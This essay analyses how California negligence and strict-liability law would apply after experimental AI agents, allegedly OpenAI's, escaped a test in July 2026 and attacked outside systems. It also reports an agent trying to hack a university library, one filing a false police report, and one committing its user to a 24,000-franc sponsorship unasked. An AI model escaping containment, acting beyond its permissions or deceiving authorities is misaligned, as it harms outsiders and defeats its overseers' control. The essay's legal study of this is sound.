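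OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

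In the first part of its reply, OpenAI appeals to industry custom, which would be evidence in a negligence case but not a defence. That argument could also hurt the company, because a problem that every laboratory has identified is foreseeable.

No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December. Four advocacy groups also brought a wider suit in November, under the Unfair Competition Law, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that the unfair practice cost them money or property.

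### If a patient had been hurt

Neither suit seeks damages for an injured person. To see how negligence would work, suppose the escaped agents had also shut down a hospital's records for a day. A doctor who can't see a patient's file gives her a drug she is allergic to, and she is permanently injured. Nothing like this happened in July, but the example otherwise assumes the facts Bonta alleges.

The patient would probably have to rely on negligence. California's strict liability for defective products applies to products a company has put on the market, and this developer was still experimenting with the model.

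She would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty. She has never dealt with the developer, but California's Civil Code imposes a duty of ordinary care toward strangers as well as customers. A judge can make an exception for a whole category of cases on policy grounds, and the developer might ask for one by arguing that it would otherwise owe a duty to everyone with an internet connection. That argument is weak where someone has suffered physical injury. Drivers owe a duty to everyone on the road, and the developer's own activity created this danger.

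Duty would be harder to establish if a criminal had used a released model to attack the hospital. Courts generally don't require one person to protect another from a third party's crime unless there is a special relationship between them or the defendant helped to create the risk. Nuclear operators face a stricter rule. Kierans and colleagues note that these operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse.

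Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. A careful developer could have predicted that agents trained to hack might attack outside computers that somebody depended on, even though nobody could have predicted that agents looking for test answers would cause an allergic reaction. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal that courts use the broader description, because failures of control are foreseeable as a class even when a particular one is not. Negligence law already works roughly this way. For example, a driver who runs a red light can be liable even if he could not have foreseen whom he would hit.

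Earlier warnings would strengthen the patient's case only if the developer knew, or should have known, about them before the attack. The date of each of the 80 incidents is therefore more useful to her than the total. Escapes in the preceding weeks would be excellent evidence. Escapes that investigators discovered after the attack would help only if a careful company would have noticed them in time, and jurors affected by hindsight bias may not distinguish what the company could have known before the attack from what was discovered later.

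The next plaintiff will have an easier time showing that the harm was foreseeable, because after the events of 2026 a developer could hardly tell a jury that no one had thought agents might act outside a test. The advocacy groups' complaint also lists an agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

### Which precaution, and would it have helped?

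To prove breach, the patient would name precautions that the developer omitted. She could draw some from OpenAI's own list of improvements. She generally could not use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, but if the developer denied that a precaution was feasible, she could use them to show that it was. A broken promise of constant oversight would also be evidence in her favour.

The developer would reply that it had to switch off some safeguards to learn what its models could do, and that this research protects the public. That is a good reason for running the test but a poor one for failing to monitor it. Under the Hand factors, the more dangerous the abilities a company deliberately leaves unrestrained, the more care it must take to contain them.

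Even with a strong case on breach, the patient could lose on causation. Suppose better monitoring would have detected the escape within six hours and the developer would then have stopped the test. If the hospital lost its records on the second day, the inadequate monitoring probably caused the patient's injury. If it lost them in the third hour, the injury would have happened anyway, and she would have to show that some other precaution, such as stronger isolation, would have prevented the attack. She would need the developer's logs to find out.

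The developer could also blame the hospital for poor security or the doctor for not asking about allergies. In California each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, but any defendant at fault may have to pay all of the victim's medical costs and lost earnings. Blaming the hospital would therefore reduce what the developer owes but might not eliminate it.

### The agents did it themselves

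The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its AI agents had acted on their own. California's AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where an Air Canada chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

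AB 316 changes less than its subject suggests. The trade groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. The committee answered that defendants could still offer relevant evidence to rebut a plaintiff's case.

That leaves judges to draw a fine distinction between two defences based on the same surprising behaviour. The developer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agents chose to attack the hospital, but it may argue that no careful developer would have expected them to do so. A judge would probably let the developer describe what the agents did, then tell the jurors to assess the people who built and supervised them.

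AB 316 also leaves the plaintiff to prove every element of a claim. Some torts, such as deliberately interfering with someone's property, require intent. If no employee wanted the agents to break into anything, the developer's loss of the autonomy defence would not prove intent.

### Who could recover what

The patient could claim her medical costs, her lost earnings and compensation for her suffering. Victims who lost only income would have a weaker claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak from a storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that businesses with no injury to people or property could not recover lost income in negligence, partly because there would be no sensible way to limit such claims.

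The same rule could exclude most of the losses from an AI-driven cyberattack. If agents shut down a hosting company, thousands of online shops might lose a day's sales, and most of them would have no claim against the developer. The hosting company would have a stronger claim if the agents had damaged its machines or data. If the agents had only copied files, the company might have to argue that its investigation costs counted as property damage.

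The Hand formula counts harm to everyone, but the damages rules don't make the developer pay for all of it. A developer deciding how much to spend on containment would therefore compare the cost with only part of the harm it might do. If an attack would cause $100 million in unrecoverable lost business and $10 million in recoverable damage, fear of negligence suits gives the developer a reason to prevent only the $10 million.

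### A one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe

Judges know these difficulties from other cases, but catastrophic risk poses a more serious problem for the test itself. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and halves a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion loss. The expected loss falls from $50 million to $25 million. Because that reduction is larger than the cost of the precaution, reasonable care requires it.

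If the initial chance is instead 1 in 20,000, the expected loss falls from $25 million to $12.5 million, and the precaution costs more than it saves. It breaks even at an initial chance of 1 in 12,500. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, and honest experts may differ by far more than a factor of two. If their estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the expected saving could be anywhere from $250 million to $250,000.

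Developers' own public statements won't settle the matter. The advocacy groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That was a guess about the whole future of the technology. It can help show that a danger was foreseeable, but a plaintiff would be misusing it by putting it into the formula as the probability that one model will cause one accident.

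The formula can still help a developer decide whether to investigate a risk further. Suppose the developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. The precaution's average saving is then $18.75 million, slightly less than its cost, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. But suppose a $1 million study would reveal which figure is right. Half the time, the study would lead the developer to buy a precaution worth $5 million more than it costs, so the study is worth $2.5 million on average, and a reasonable developer would commission it. Real studies give less certain answers, but a jury can more easily judge whether a company seriously investigated the risk than whether its final number was right.

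Shavell's point about harm too large for a company to pay for applies here too. A developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance would lose at most $100 billion in the disaster, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $10 million to the company. Halving that chance reduces the company's expected loss by $5 million. The company will not spend $20 million on a precaution that does this, even though the precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $25 million.

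Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover. But according to the advocacy groups, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic incident. The nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available. The cap makes quick compensation more likely up to that amount, but it does not reduce the harm from a disaster that exceeds it.

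Negligence law relies on a court's judgment after the event. In the worst cases, nobody would be left to bring a claim, or no functioning court would be left to hear it. The developer would still have failed to take reasonable care, but the threat of a lawsuit could not have influenced it.

### Strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer's liability should not depend on whether it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. The legal term for such activities is "abnormally dangerous." In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues for treating AI similarly, partly because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

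Under this rule, the patient would have to prove only that the developer's agents caused her injury, not that better monitoring was worth its cost. A court would not have to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. The developer would make its own estimate, with better information than any jury has, and pay if it was wrong.

Courts probably would not adopt strict liability on their own. Under the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Few companies train frontier models, although many people use them. The first condition is harder to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a chemical leak from a railway tank car, because ordinary care could have prevented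 it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's attack resulted from poor isolation and monitoring. A developer could use that allegation to argue that reasonable care would have prevented the attack, so negligence law is enough. State legislatures could impose strict liability by statute, as Weil also suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, without meeting the Restatement's conditions.

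Another objection is that making developers pay for all the harm their models cause could deter them from releasing models that benefit society overall. For example, a model might be worth $10 billion to its users, earn its developer $2 billion and cause $3 billion of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society would gain $7 billion from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and so would not release it. Weil answers that harm to outsiders is a real cost, which someone bears whether or not the developer does. That answer is persuasive in the patient's case, but less so for widely shared benefits, such as medical research, for which the developer cannot charge the full value.

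Strict liability alone does not address losses too large for a company to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. Suppose each round of testing carries a 1% chance of a small escape that does $5 million of damage, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The risk of disaster adds $1 million to each round's expected harm. Since only one round in 100 leads to a small escape and a lawsuit, the court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages in each lawsuit to make the developer bear that risk.

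American courts would resist such an award. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and that courts are wary of high multiples of compensation. The award in this example is 20 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would satisfy due process. The commentary still argues that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter. Even if judges accepted that, they would need to know the probability of the disaster to set the amount. If it were one in 100 million instead of one in a million, the right addition would be $1 million. The proposal therefore only moves the measurement problem to a different stage of the case.

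Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. He would reserve the extra damages for cases where the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The July attack might qualify, since better containment helps against both. But some disasters may come without warning, and Weil accepts that the prospect of liability is unlikely to deter developers enough in those cases.

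### A "reasonable agent"

Yao keeps fault but changes what a court would examine. Instead of asking jurors whether an agent's behaviour was reasonable, he asks whether its developer had built in four features:

- the agent describes any irreversible, costly or legally important action, or one that affects outsiders, and waits for approval;
- it shows how certain it is and where its information came from;
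- it checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals;
- it keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Under Yao's standard, the developer should have made the agent ask the user first.

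This standard is attractive because an expert can inspect the code and records and report whether the features exist. Yao would also count missing records against whoever controlled them, which would help a plaintiff like the patient, who otherwise depends on her opponent for evidence. Some coding agents already ask for approval before they run commands or use the network, which shows that part of the standard is practicable.

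Yao acknowledges that users may get so used to approval requests that they click through them, and that nobody has tested the standard on real cases. A feature can also exist without working well, so experts would soon argue about whether an agent asked for approval often enough, which is again a question of reasonableness.

The standard only partly fits the July attack. Yao designed it around a user who delegates a task, but the people harmed by the escaped agents never delegated anything. Making agents stop for permission before every risky step would also defeat a test of what they do unsupervised, though a developer can let them act freely inside the test and still require approval for any contact with the outside world. Yao's reasoning about users who choose an autonomous mode does apply to developers. He regards that choice as a deliberate relaxation of control that can increase the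 user's share of the fault, and a developer that removes safeguards for an experiment makes the same choice with more knowledge.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Of these proposals, only a duty that officials can enforce in advance could work against a harm that nobody could compensate, because it doesn't depend on the developer's assets or on a surviving plaintiff. Kierans and colleagues argue that discussion of liability should begin when a risk becomes visible, and stress that the danger can arise during development, before a company sells anything.

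July's events support them on that point. A law that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered an attack by experimental models, and New York's abandoned ban on deploying dangerous models might not have either. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began. Bonta's suit shows that existing law also lets a state act without waiting for a serious injury, but he sued four months after the attack.

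Anthropic's objection to SB 1047, that officials may not know which precautions work, applies fully here. A mistaken order could delay useful research or make a company spend money on the wrong safeguard. In the example of the $20 million precaution, a regulator has no better way than a jury to choose between estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. But it can require the study that would narrow the range, and can do so while the answer is still useful. It can also order basic containment and monitoring, which are worth their cost under almost any estimate.

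A regulator also needs to know what is happening inside the company. California's reporting rules did not cover the July attack, and Bonta is still trying to get details of the other incidents. A wider duty to report every escape, harmful or not, would help, but a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the July escape from Hugging Face, so a duty to monitor for escapes would have to come first.
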